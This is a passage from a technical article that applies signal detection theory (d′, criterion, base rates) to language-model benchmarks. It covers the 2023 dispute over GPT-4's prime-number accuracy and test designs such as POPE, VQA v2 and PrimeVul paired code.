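| **Not affected by the base rate** | d′ (if its assumptions hold), AUC | hit rate, false-alarm rate, balanced accuracy, Youden's J |
| **Affected by the base rate** | average precision | accuracy, precision, F1, MCC |

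Average precision summarises precision over all thresholds. In one scenario that Baygin and colleagues constructed, it fell from 0.884 to 0.354 when the base rate fell from 50% to 1%, while AUC stayed at 0.866.

All these calculations assume that H and F stay the same when the mix changes. This assumption is reasonable if the model sees one question at a time and the items of each kind are equally hard on both tests. It can fail if the prompt reveals the mix.

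### The criterion that maximises accuracy

For a given d′ and base rate, one criterion yields the highest accuracy. Substituting the formulas for H and F into the formula for accuracy gives

accuracy = b × Φ(d′/2 − c) + (1 − b) × Φ(d′/2 + c)

Raising c slightly loses some hits and gains some correct rejections. Accuracy peaks where the two effects cancel, which is where the derivative is zero:

b × φ(d′/2 − c) = (1 − b) × φ(d′/2 + c)

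Here φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x, which is proportional to e^(−x²/2). Dividing one height by the other leaves e^(c × d′) = (1 − b)/b, and taking logarithms gives

c = ln[(1 − b)/b] / d′

*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* gives the same result in different notation. On a diagram, this is the point where the two bell curves cross after each is scaled by its share of the items.

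The earlier version's criterion of 0 is ideal for a test with equal numbers of yes and no items. With a d′ of 1.5, the later version's criterion of 1 is ideal for a test with 18% yes items. A developer who tuned a model with this d′ on a test with 10% yes items would get a criterion of 1.46 and an accuracy of 91%, only a point better than answering no to everything. The same model would score 61% on a balanced test and 31% on one with 90% yes items.

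The formula also makes c harder to compare between versions that differ in skill. At a base rate of 10%, the best criterion is 2.20 for a model with a d′ of 1 and 1.10 for a model with a d′ of 2, because better evidence leaves less reason to rely on the base rate. A newer version can therefore have a lower c just because it is more skilled, even when both versions use the best criterion for the same mix. For this reason, *Failure to Affect Decision Criteria During Recognition Memory*, a brain-stimulation study, statistically removed the part of c that d′ predicted.

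Language models are often far from the best criterion. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested 12 open models on yes/no sets with equal numbers of each answer and found a moderate bias towards no. To correct it, they took each answer's log probability and subtracted that answer's average over 100 held-out questions, which moves the criterion without changing the ranking of the items. This raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on one set of reading questions from 59.0% to about 88%. But a correction estimated on one dataset seldom suited another, and only 22% of such transfers kept at least 80% of the benefit. Differences in the share of yes items can't explain this, because all the datasets were balanced.

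### When a skewed mix is right

If a model will be used on a skewed mix of items, a test with the same skew gives the accuracy its users will get. Suppose a company screens documents, 10% of which need attention, and both kinds of error are equally harmful. The later version is the better product for this company, with 90% accuracy against 77%, although it is no better at telling the documents apart. The earlier version is better for a company whose documents need attention half the time. If the test report gives H and F, each company can calculate the accuracy for its own mix.

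Errors rarely cost the same, though. If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, the best criterion becomes

c = ln[(1 − b)/(k × b)] / d′

With 10% yes items, a d′ of 1.5 and k = 20, this gives a criterion of −0.53, so the model should lean towards yes even though most correct answers are no. Per 1,000 documents, the earlier version's errors would do as much harm as 657 false alarms. The later version's errors would do as much harm as 1,233, nearly twice as many, even though its accuracy is higher.

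Baygin and colleagues used the same base rate and cost ratio to compare five ways of setting a threshold for a single set of simulated scores. The threshold chosen to maximise F1 had the highest F1, 0.738, but also the highest cost, 473.5 per 1,000 cases. A threshold chosen to catch at least 95% of the yes items had a cost of 274.0 and an F1 of 0.515.

### Why test sets are skewed

Some skewed test sets suited the study they were built for and caused problems only when other researchers reused them. One is the list of 500 primes between 1,000 and 20,000 from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether models defend a wrong answer with claims they can recognise as false. A model that wrongly denied that a number was prime would usually offer a factorisation, and the researchers could ask it separately about the factors. A model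 that wrongly called a composite prime would have offered no similar claim to check. Across all the study's questions, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its false claims when shown them on their own.

The study had two more lists of 500 questions, one about US senators and one about flight connections, and the correct answer to every question on them was no. When GPT-4 answered without first reasoning step by step, it got fewer than half right on each of the three lists. It therefore mostly said no to the questions about primes and yes to those about senators and flights, so the answer it favored depended on the type of question. It averaged 16.6% correct across the lists, while a program that always said yes would have scored 33%.

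Chen and colleagues used this study's primes to compare GPT-4 versions and added 500 composites in a revision. *SCE* (2025) reused the primes and the senators to test methods of detecting false answers. In its prime set, every true answer is "yes" and every false one is "no", so a detector could get a perfect score from that word alone.

Other sets are skewed because of how people ask questions. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) built *BoolQ* from Google searches because they wanted yes/no questions from people who did not know the answer and had not been told to write such questions. In the training set, 62.31% of the answers are yes. In a sample of 200 questions, the share ranged from 55% for questions about definitions to 74% for questions about whether an event happened. In two other collections, QuAC and MS MARCO, 80% of the answers to yes/no questions were yes. On a test with BoolQ's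 mix, the later version in the worked example would score 61%, slightly less than it would by always answering yes.

Refusal tests often contain only one kind of request. If a refusal counts as a yes, a set of only harmful requests has a base rate of 100%. Such a set suits a developer who wants to know how often harmful answers get through. A set of only harmless requests has a base rate of 0% and measures needless refusals. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of sensitive questions and recorded only how often it answered directly. The June version answered fewer than the March version, but that figure alone can't show whether it had become better at recognising danger or more reluctant in general.

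### Guesses that follow the examples in the prompt

Testers often put a few solved examples in the prompt before the real question, a method called few-shot prompting. The examples show the model the task, but they can also change its default guess. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 favoured whichever answer was most common among the examples, and named this majority-label bias. The order of the examples also affected the answers. After three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, a small version of GPT-3 called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Much of the lost accuracy came from a misplaced threshold. With one prompt, the model called too many reviews positive, but raising the probability required for "positive" from 50% to 68% brought accuracy to 94%.

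The effect also appears in models newer than GPT-3. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet example photographs of skin lesions with their diagnoses. The models called more new lesions malignant when a larger share of the examples were malignant. The researchers advise matching the mix of examples to the population in which the model will be used.

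The evidence on model size is mixed. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found a weaker effect in larger and instruction-tuned models when it used four examples. Liu (*In-Context Fixation*, 2026) gave six base models of up to 8 billion parameters eight examples that all had the same label. Accuracy on items with the other label was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% after balanced examples, and it fell the most in the largest model. That model still got 42% right when seven of the eight examples had the same label and 0% when all eight did, so one-label prompts may be a special case. In a smaller Llama model, the middle layers held the correct answer almost every time before later layers overrode it, which suggests the model could still work it out.

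Examples can also bias a model that grades other models. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B accept or reject 200 fixed answers to questions about videos. People had accepted 56.5% of these answers. The model accepted 55% to 58% when at most half of its four examples were acceptances, and 86% when three were. The paper's error counts give a d′ of 0.82 for the set with three acceptances, within the range of 0.42 to 0.92 for the other sets, but a c of −1.1, compared with −0.2 to −0.1 for the others. The judge became more lenient, but no better or worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Testers who change a judge's examples between evaluations of two model versions could therefore record an improvement that never happened. The study included only one set with mostly acceptances, which also had a different mix of question types, so the size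 of the effect is uncertain.

Skewed examples do the least visible damage when the test has the same skew. In *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3.5-27B 689 labelled reasoning steps, 77% of them correct, and asked it to judge whether each of 462 test steps was correct. Of the test steps, 358 (also 77%) were correct. The model's accuracy was 84.85%, but it rejected only 42 of the 104 wrong steps, so its balanced accuracy was 69.07%. If "correct" counts as yes, its d′ was about 1.7 and its criterion −1.1, whereas the best criterion for this mix would have been −0.7. The model therefore favoured "correct" more than the mix justified, but using the best criterion would have raised its accuracy by only about one percentage point.

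Examples drawn at random from a skewed benchmark tend to reproduce its mix of yes and no items. A version that follows them closely may move towards the best criterion for that benchmark and score higher than one that ignores them, with no gain in d′. Giving both versions the same examples in the same order doesn't rule this out, because one may respond to them more strongly than the other.

### Rare targets and human searchers

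People also adjust to the mix of yes and no items. In visual search, people who look for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage X-rays, miss a larger share of them than people who look for common ones, partly because they become less willing to report a target. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

That reluctance can be the best policy for someone who wants to be right as often as possible. By the formula for the best criterion, a searcher with a d′ of 3 should miss 7% of targets when half the images contain one, and 51% when one image in a hundred does. This would be a bad policy at an airport, where a missed weapon matters far more than an unnecessary bag search. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at a base rate of 1% would be 0 again, and the searcher should miss only 7%.

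The prevalence effect also limits what a balanced test can predict. A screener who finds 93% of the weapons in a training session where half the bags contain one may find far fewer at work, where weapons are rare, even though their eyesight is just as good. A language model that sees each question separately can't learn the share of yes items this way, but one that sees many questions or solved examples in the same prompt might.

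## The 2023 dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

On 18 July 2023, Chen and colleagues released their comparison of the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Each question on the prime test named a number, such as 17077, and told the model to think step by step before answering "[Yes]" or "[No]". GPT-4's fall in accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4% got most of the attention, but GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. If the test measured mathematical skill, these results would mean that GPT-4 lost the ability to recognise primes in the same three months in which GPT-3.5 gained it.

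The researchers' explanation was based on how the models followed the instruction to think step by step, known as chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 followed it in March, when its replies averaged 821 characters. In June they averaged 3.8 characters, about the length of "[No]". In March, GPT-3.5 tended to write "[No]" before reasoning, so a reply could open with the wrong answer and then correctly conclude that the number was prime. By June it usually reasoned first.

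### Composites without small factors

Narayanan and Kapoor replied before the end of the month with *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They tested the same models on 500 composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, the same range as the original primes. Each number was the product of two primes, and they discarded any with a factor below 30 so that a model could not spot a composite from its last digit. They found that GPT-4 had switched from answering "prime" to answering "composite" and that GPT-3.5 had switched the other way, and they judged all four versions "equally awful".

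They also doubted that the long March replies contained any real testing. A number up to 20,000 is prime if none of the 34 primes below 142 divides it. For 19997, the March version of GPT-4 listed 33 of those primes and said that none of them divided the number, but it didn't show any divisions. A reply like this calls any number prime unless an easier check has already ruled it out.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the line between testing a number and pretending to test it is unclear. They would accept a reply that gives the remainder for every possible factor as a real test, but not one that only lists the factors. Chen and colleagues later published replies on both sides of that line. When they asked about 19997 again, the March version wrote out a quotient for each of the 33 primes. For 4323, it wrote that dividing by 3 gives "1441 with a remainder", although 3 × 1441 is exactly 4323.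 It made the same mistake with 11 and concluded that the number was prime. The researchers also inspected the replies to eight randomly chosen numbers and found the logic mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions. Eight replies are too few to show how often the model did the arithmetic, but they make it hard to argue that it never did.

### Rebuilding the answer tables

The researchers expanded their test on 1 August, two weeks after the first version, according to the changelog of *LLM Drifts* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the study's public data release. They kept the 500 primes and added 500 randomly chosen composites between 1,000 and 20,000. On this expanded test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. A further revision in October kept these scores.

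The revised paper also gives the four answer tables, as percentages of all 1,000 numbers. Converting them to counts makes it possible to calculate d′ and c:

| Version | Primes called prime (of 500) | Composites called prime (of 500) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 488 | 147 | 84.0% | 2.52 | −0.72 |
| GPT-4, June | 12 | 1 | 51.1% | 0.90 | 2.43 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 74 | 78 | 49.6% | −0.03 | 1.03 |
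| GPT-3.5, June | 434 | 151 | 76.2% | 1.64 | −0.30 |

In these figures, a reply with no clear answer counts as a failure to say "prime". GPT-4 gave 4 such replies in March, and GPT-3.5 gave 46 in June. Leaving out these replies would raise the d′ of the June GPT-3.5 to about 1.8.

GPT-4's criterion rose by more than 3 units. In March it leaned towards "prime", and in June it called 987 of the 1,000 numbers composite. Chen and colleagues noted this "strong bias" in their revision and cited Narayanan and Kapoor for a similar finding. But d′ also fell by 1.6 for GPT-4 and rose by 1.7 for GPT-3.5. At face value, each model changed in both its default guess and its skill, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that only the default guess had changed.

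The d′ of 0.90 for the June GPT-4 depends on the one composite it called prime. If it had called two composites prime, d′ would have been 0.67. With one false alarm among 500 composites, the 95% interval for the true false-alarm rate is 0.005% to 1.1%. If the hit rate is taken as exact, d′ ranges from 1.9 down to 0.3 across that interval. It is probably not zero, because 12 of the 13 numbers that the June version called prime were prime, and a split at least that favourable would occur about once in 600 tries if its answers were unrelated to primality. Even a d′ of 1.9 is below the March value of 2.52, so sampling error alone doesn't explain the fall.

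The March figures for GPT-3.5 are also doubtful because they are inconsistent. In July the researchers reported a hit rate of 7.4%, or 37 primes correctly identified, but the revised table lists 74. The hit rates for the other three model versions did not change. With 37 hits, d′ would be −0.44 instead of −0.03. The August text also gives two accuracies for the March version of GPT-3.5 under the step-by-step prompt, 49.6% in a chart and 56.8% in a table.

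### Why the two balanced sets disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor's set and the revised set both produce tests with as many composites as primes. The March GPT-4 did well on one test and no better than chance on the other, and this difference comes from the composites used, not the base rate.

Of the 16,907 composites between 1,000 and 20,000, 11,401 end in an even digit or a 5, and no prime in that range does. A program that labeled every number prime unless it ended in one of those digits would get all the primes and 67.4% of the composites right. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, its accuracy would be 83.7%. GPT-4 scored 84.0% in March. If the test used Narayanan and Kapoor's composites, none of which ends in an even digit or a 5, the program would label every number prime and score 50%.

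Only 906 of the 16,907 composites have no prime factor below 30, so a random sample of 500 would contain about 27 of them. The revised test therefore measures how a model does on typical numbers, most of which are easy to classify, while Narayanan and Kapoor's test measures how it does on the few that are harder.

The last-digit program would have a d′ of about 3.5 on the random composites, higher than any of the four model versions, even though it can't find a factor other than 2 or 5. It can also show what a change of default guess does to d′. Suppose that the program still rules out numbers by their last digit, but calls only a share, g, of the remaining numbers prime. All the primes are among the remaining numbers, and so are 32.6% of the composites, which gives

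H = g

F = 0.326 × g

Setting g to each version's hit rate yields a prediction for its false alarms, and from these a predicted d′:

| Version | Composites called prime, predicted | Observed | d′, predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 159 | 147 | 2.45 | 2.52 |
| GPT-4, June | 4 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 24 | 78 | 0.62 | −0.03 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 141 | 151 | 1.69 | 1.64 |

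The program has the same information in the first two rows. Only its default guess changes, yet d′ falls from 2.45 to 0.44. The program can identify some numbers as composite with certainty but can't tell whether the rest are prime, so its evidence doesn't form the two equal bell curves that d′ assumes.

Both of GPT-4's observed counts are within chance variation of the predicted counts. The drop in its d′ from 2.52 to 0.90 therefore does not necessarily mean that it became worse at distinguishing primes from composites. A model with exactly the same ability in June as in March, but the opposite default answer when it could not tell, could have produced both tables.

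The June GPT-3.5 fits the same account, but the March version doesn't. The March version labeled 78 composites prime, where the program would have labeled about 24, and it labeled composites prime as often as it did primes. Its first answer apparently did not depend even on the last digit. The two versions therefore did differ in how well their answers separated primes from composites, and answering before reasoning is a likely cause.

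These predictions match totals, which different methods can also produce. The published replies offer some support for the account. Chen and colleagues report that the March GPT-4 correctly identified composites divisible by 2 or 5, such as 16450 and 9175. Their example of a mistake, 4323, is odd and doesn't end in 5. The individual answers would test the account properly. If it is right, few of the 147 composites that GPT-4 called prime in March should end in an even digit or a 5. *LLM Drifts* has a file listing each question with the model's answer, so checking this requires only a count.

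Even if GPT-4 used some other method, 84% was not an impressive score. Adding a second schoolroom check, which finds multiples of 3 by adding up the digits, would raise the program's score to 91%. The March version had a paragraph or more to work on each number and still missed that 4323 is a multiple of 3.

### When the steps disappear from the reply

The evidence suggests that GPT-4 fell back on a default guess largely because it skipped the reasoning, so the two are not rival explanations for its change.

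On the 1,000 numbers of the revised test, GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. To measure the effect of the written steps, Chen and colleagues also asked the questions without the instruction to think step by step. GPT-4 then scored 59.6% in March and about 51% in June, so the gap between the versions was about 9 points, compared with 33 points with the instruction. The instruction added 24 points to the March score and almost nothing to the June score, because the June version did not follow it.

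Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the March version favored "prime" or "composite" when it answered at once. If it ruled out numbers by their last digit in this condition too, its accuracy would be ½ + 0.337 × g, where g is the share of the remaining numbers it called prime. Its accuracy was 59.6%, so it would have called about 28% of the primes prime, compared with 97.6% when it wrote out its steps.

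An independent result on the same 500 primes is close to this estimate. Zhang and colleagues, who made the list, published their paper in May 2023, so they must have used a version of GPT-4 from before the June release. GPT-4 answered yes for 126 of the numbers (25%) when they asked only whether each was prime, and for 463 (93%) when they added "Let's think step by step".

The March GPT-4 therefore seems to have had two default guesses, "composite" when it answered at once and "prime" when it wrote out its steps. The second default makes sense if the model usually looked for an obvious factor, found none, and concluded that the number was prime. The June version answered at once whatever the prompt, so its default was always "composite". Kapoor's suggestion that OpenAI had trained the later version on more composites isn't needed to explain most of the switch, although something else must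 have reduced the share of "prime" answers from about 28% to 2.4%.

GPT-3.5's results show how much the wording of the instruction can matter. Zhang and colleagues found that the model made only 2 mistakes on the 500 primes when asked to think step by step. In their first report, Chen and colleagues found that the March version got 7.4% of the same list right. The two teams probably tested the same release. Zhang and colleagues let the model reply freely and read the results by hand, while Chen and colleagues asked for an answer in brackets, which the model tended to put at the start of its reply. Because the list held no composites, neither result shows whether GPT-3.5 could recognise a prime.

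The happy-number test provides a check that doesn't rely on yes/no questions, because GPT-4 had to count the happy numbers in an interval. The intervals varied in length and in how many happy numbers they contained, so GPT-4 could not have reached its step-by-step score of 83.6% in March by always guessing the same number. It had to carry out the repeated squaring and adding to get that many right.

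In June GPT-4 again had a default guess, answering 1 to most of the questions. Of the first 10,000 whole numbers, 1,442 are happy. If they were scattered at random, an interval of 6 to 10 numbers (the lengths in the main test) would contain exactly one happy number 36% to 40% of the time. The June score of 35.2% is therefore roughly what a program could get by always answering 1. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with intervals of 4 to 7 numbers and saw a similar pattern.

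### What each side got right

Narayanan and Kapoor were right on their central point, that a list containing only primes could not support the claim in Chen and colleagues' first abstract that the March GPT-4 was "very good at identifying prime numbers". Chen and colleagues changed this in their revision to "reasonable at identifying prime vs. composite numbers", but the last-digit calculation suggests that even this overstated the model's ability.

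Narayanan and Kapoor were less convincing when they treated the missing reasoning as a side issue. They confirmed that the June version no longer wrote out its steps, but argued that this didn't change the main problem, because the models weren't carrying out the test for primes even when they appeared to reason. That is a fair answer for the composites they tested, on which all four versions failed. It doesn't hold for happy numbers, where the written steps roughly tripled GPT-4's score in March. Chen and colleagues added the happy-number test after Narayanan and Kapoor replied.

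The happy-number result shows that GPT-4's June version no longer did the same work when given the same prompt, which is a serious loss for anyone who relied on that prompt. But the June version fell short by skipping the work, so we can't tell from its score whether it was still capable of doing it. A prompt that got it to write out its steps would have been a better test. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, where giving the same answer every time scores poorly, GPT-4's score fell by only about 4 points between March and June, although 12% of its answers changed.

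Chen and colleagues came to see a decline in following instructions as a primary factor behind GPT-4's changes. They gave it three simple formatting instructions, singly and in pairs. On single instructions, the March and June versions differed by at most 4 points. When the model had to remove quotation marks and add a comma to each word, the June version did 24 points worse than the March version. When it had to add commas and capitalise letters, the June version did 9.2 points worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou called this decline "one common factor behind the many behavior drifts" in a shorter workshop paper, *Analyzing ChatGPT’s Behavior Shifts Over Time*. Their view is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's, since whether a model follows an instruction is part of its behaviour.

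For months, a rumour had circulated among users that OpenAI was making GPT-4 worse on purpose, perhaps to save on computing costs. OpenAI denied it, and neither side in the dispute made that accusation. Zaharia confirmed to Narayanan and Kapoor that the study did not suggest it. On 20 July, according to Scientific American, OpenAI employees added a note to a company blog post acknowledging that most metrics had improved but performance on some tasks might have got worse.

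### How the press reported it

Early reports mostly repeated the two percentages without mentioning that every number on the list was prime. The day after the study came out, Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem...*, told Fortune's readers that GPT-4 had correctly called 17077 prime 97.6% of the times it was asked in March. The researchers had actually asked about 500 different numbers. This error hid the flaw, because readers who thought the test used a single number had no reason to ask whether it included composites. The German broadcaster DW reported that the study backed up users' complaints, and Digital Trends quoted a post that called the June version "objectively worse".

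Some commentators were sceptical from the start. On 20 July, Willison (2023), a programmer, linked to a report in which experts questioned the study, and wrote that people were probably noticing more of GPT-4's flaws as the novelty wore off. He thought the lack of release notes might matter more, because developers could not build dependable software on a model that changed without explanation.

The trade press soon picked up the revised numbers, but the confusion persisted. On 9 August, AIwire (2023) reported the fall from 84.0% to 51.1% as a change in how well GPT-4 identified prime numbers, although GPT-4 had got nearly all the primes right in March and its mistakes were mainly about composites. An AI newsletter, *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be*, reported that Narayanan and Kapoor had tested the models on non-primes and "obtained far better performance". This was true only of the June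 GPT-4 and the March GPT-3.5, which called almost everything composite. The March GPT-4 and the June GPT-3.5 did badly on non-primes, and Narayanan and Kapoor had concluded that none of the four versions had any skill at the task.

Scientific American opened its August article with the original figures of 97.6% and 2.4%, but said GPT-4's ability to identify primes probably hadn't changed much. Zou told the magazine that it was "very difficult to say, in general," whether the models were getting better or worse. When the study appeared in the Harvard Data Science Review in 2024, Chen and colleagues used the 84% figure in the abstract.

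## Designing tests that a default guess cannot pass

VQA (visual question answering), released in 2015, was the first large test that asked models questions about photographs. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that a program could score 87% on questions beginning "Do you see a" by always answering "yes", without looking at the photograph or reading the rest of the question. The people who wrote the questions could see the photograph, so they seldom asked about an object, such as a clock tower, that wasn't in it.

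Test designers can make default guesses useless in several ways, from balancing the answers to making the model choose between two items. The stronger designs remove more shortcuts, but some also change which ability the test measures.

### Equal numbers of yes and no items

A constant answer scores only 50% on a test with equal numbers of yes and no items, but the balance has to hold within each type of question. Zhang and colleagues' 500 primes (always yes) and 500 senator questions (always no) would together make a balanced test. A model with one default guess for numbers and another for politicians could score anything from 0% to 100% on it without knowing any of the answers.

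A shift in criterion can still change the score on a balanced test, so testers need to report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

### No items that are hard to reject

A balanced test is still easy to pass if most of the items whose answer is no share an obvious feature, as the random composites in the GPT-4 dispute did. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du et al., 2023) introduced POPE, a benchmark that grades these items by difficulty. Models that read both images and text must say whether a photograph contains a given object, and the correct answer is yes half the time. POPE selects the absent objects in three ways. "Random" objects can be anything not in the photograph. "Popular" objects are common in the image collection as a whole. "Adversarial" objects usually appear together with something in the photograph, such as a fork when the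 photograph shows a knife and a plate.

POPE also reports the yes-rate, the share of all questions that the model answers yes. On a balanced test this is the average of H and F, so a rate far from 50% reveals a lean. An early LLaVA model answered yes to 95% of the questions with random objects and 99% of those with adversarial ones. InstructBLIP, a better model, had a hit rate of 95.1% in all three conditions, because the yes questions were the same. The published scores give these values:

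| Absent objects | Yes-rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 57% | 18% | 89% | 2.57 | −0.37 |
| Popular | 62% | 30% | 83% | 2.19 | −0.56 |
| Adversarial | 73% | 51% | 72% | 1.63 | −0.84 |

The model is the same in every row. Harder questions whose correct answer is "no" give it more evidence for "yes", so more of them pass the same threshold, and the model looks more biased on both the yes-rate and c. This is another reason to give both versions the same questions.

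Mistakes in the answer key can have a similar effect. If the key wrongly lists an object as absent, a model's correct "yes" counts as a false alarm. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, relabelled POPE's photographs and found that errors were more common in some subsets than others. Correcting the errors changed the ranking of models.

### Matched pairs

POPE's yes and no items ask about different objects, so a model can still raise its score by relying on how common each object is. VQA v2 prevents this by keeping the question and changing the photograph. Goyal and colleagues showed people a question, its photograph and a set of similar photographs, and asked them to pick a similar one that would change the answer. The question "Is the umbrella upside down?" comes with one photograph where the answer is yes and another where it is no, so a model cannot get both right from the wording alone.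 Models trained on the original VQA dataset scored six or seven points lower on VQA v2.

Testers can also check for blind answers by removing the image. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, replaced the images for 1,000 questions, 350 of them from POPE, with black ones and put the questions to nine open models. Pixtral-12B gave a definite answer 72% of the time, whereas the two Qwen3-VL models declined or said that the image was blank 93% to 98% of the time. An answer to a black image doesn't prove that a model ignores real ones. In 28% of all cases, the model's output depended on the image and the model detected that the image was missing, but it still made up an answer. The test therefore shows more about what a model guesses without an image and less about how well it uses a real one.

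Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, matched the yes and no questions even more closely. For their benchmark, POPEv2, they took 500 photographs, covered one object in each with a black patch, and asked whether the object was there in the original and in the altered copy. Ten of the eleven models were biased towards answering yes. LLaVA-1.5-7B was right on 95.4% of the originals and 49.0% of the altered copies. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, from the next generation, was right on 92.8% and 66.2%, so its overall accuracy was seven points higher.

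Most of that gain came from a weaker bias towards answering yes. The criterion, c, moved from −0.86 to −0.52, while sensitivity, d′, rose from 1.66 to 1.88, a difference that could be chance with 500 photographs of each kind. If d′ had stayed at 1.66 and only the criterion had moved, accuracy would still have risen from 72% to 77%. Qwen2-VL models of different sizes differ in both sensitivity and bias. The 2B model had a d′ of 2.77, while the 72B model had a d′ of 1.97 and a stronger bias towards yes.

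A model can't tell the two members of a matched pair apart by cues they share, but it can still use any cue that differs between them. In POPEv2, every altered copy has a black patch and no original does, so a model could get a perfect score by answering "no" whenever it saw a black patch and "yes" otherwise, without recognising any objects.

### Scoring pairs of vulnerable and repaired code

Software security has produced the most detailed results on matched pairs. PrimeVul, a dataset by Ding, Fu and colleagues, tests whether a model can tell if code has a security flaw. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) counts 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions in it, so a program that called everything harmless would be right 97% of the time. A paired subset matches each vulnerable function with the version in which programmers fixed the flaw. This makes the classes equal in size, but some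 measures still reward a default guess. *AEGIS* (2026) points out that calling everything vulnerable earns an F1 of 0.67 on the test set's 435 pairs.

PrimeVul scores each pair of vulnerable and repaired code as a unit, with four possible outcomes: the model labels both versions correctly, calls both vulnerable, calls both benign, or labels both incorrectly. A model that always gives the same answer gets no pairs right.

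A model that guesses at random does better than that. If it flags each version with probability p, whatever the code says, it gets both right with probability p × (1 − p) and both wrong equally often. At p = 0.5, it gets 25% of pairs right. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested 68 models on 1,000 pairs from PrimeVul and other sources, and 65 of them scored below 25%. These models tended to give both versions the same answer because most of the code is the same in both. Random guesses are independent of each other, so the models' lower scores don't mean they were less skilled than random guessing.

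Subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones removes the reward for random answers. The result, the net score, turns out to be a familiar measure. The hit rate is the share of pairs with both right plus the share with both called vulnerable. The false-alarm rate is the share with both called vulnerable plus the share reversed. Taking one from the other gives

H − F = both right − reversed

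so the net score is Youden's J. It is zero for any guess that ignores the code, but it can still change when only the criterion moves. The outcomes for five of the models, with d′ and c calculated from them, show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Model | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called benign | Reversed | Net score | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.22 | 0.62 | −0.48 |
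| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.16 | 0.42 | −0.34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −1.23 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The small Qwen3-8B gets more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8, but only because its answers vary more, which also produces six times as many reversals. GPT-5.2 gets far fewer pairs right than Opus and has a lower net score, yet the two have about the same d′. GPT-5.2 flags nearly everything, so it rarely clears the repaired version of a pair. Flagging nearly everything also gave it the highest F1 of the seven commercial and large open models in the study.

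All these d′ values are low. For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On 200 of PrimeVul's own pairs, the seven main models got 7% to 18% right, which is not clearly better than the 12.9% GPT-4 scored in 2024 with step-by-step reasoning.

Reasoning can shift a model's response bias without making it better at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested a DeepSeek model on 187 PrimeVul pairs with reasoning off and then on. Without reasoning, it found 45% of the vulnerable functions and called 36% of all functions vulnerable. With reasoning, it found 78% of the vulnerable functions and called 69% of all functions vulnerable. Judged by hit rate alone, this looks like a large improvement, but d′ is roughly 0.5 either way.

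Some researchers object that these tests leave out information the model needs. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, give the example of a repaired function that seems to carry on after running out of memory, but actually calls a helper function, defined elsewhere, that stops the program. A model that is given only the repaired function has good reason to flag it. Li and colleagues built 2,000 pairs that include the surrounding code, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 67% accuracy on them. They also checked the models' stated reasons, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the others. Missing context affects both versions of a model, so it is unlikely to create a difference between them. It can hide a difference, though, by keeping both scores near the bottom.

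### Asking the question both ways

A test can also keep the content and reverse the question. "Is it true that Ashwin will probably be at the party?" and "Is it false that Ashwin will probably be at the party?" have opposite correct answers, so a model that always says yes gets one of them wrong. Hasan and colleagues used this design in their 14,320-prompt benchmark of logical inference.

A model's competence floor is the lower of its accuracy on items whose correct answer is yes and its accuracy on items whose correct answer is no. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that answers by coin flip has a floor of 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.675. Qwen3-0.6B, which nearly always said yes, had a floor of 0.095 despite an overall accuracy of 0.548.

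The floor is easy to calculate and exposes a strong lean at once, but it mixes the lean with skill. In the equal-variance model, the hit rate exceeds one half when c is below d′/2, and accuracy on no items exceeds one half when c is above −d′/2. A model therefore clears 0.5 if its criterion lies within d′/2 of zero on either side. With no lean at all, the slightest skill is enough. Two of the 29 models show what the minimum hides:

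| Model | Accuracy on yes items | Accuracy on no items | Floor | d′ | c |
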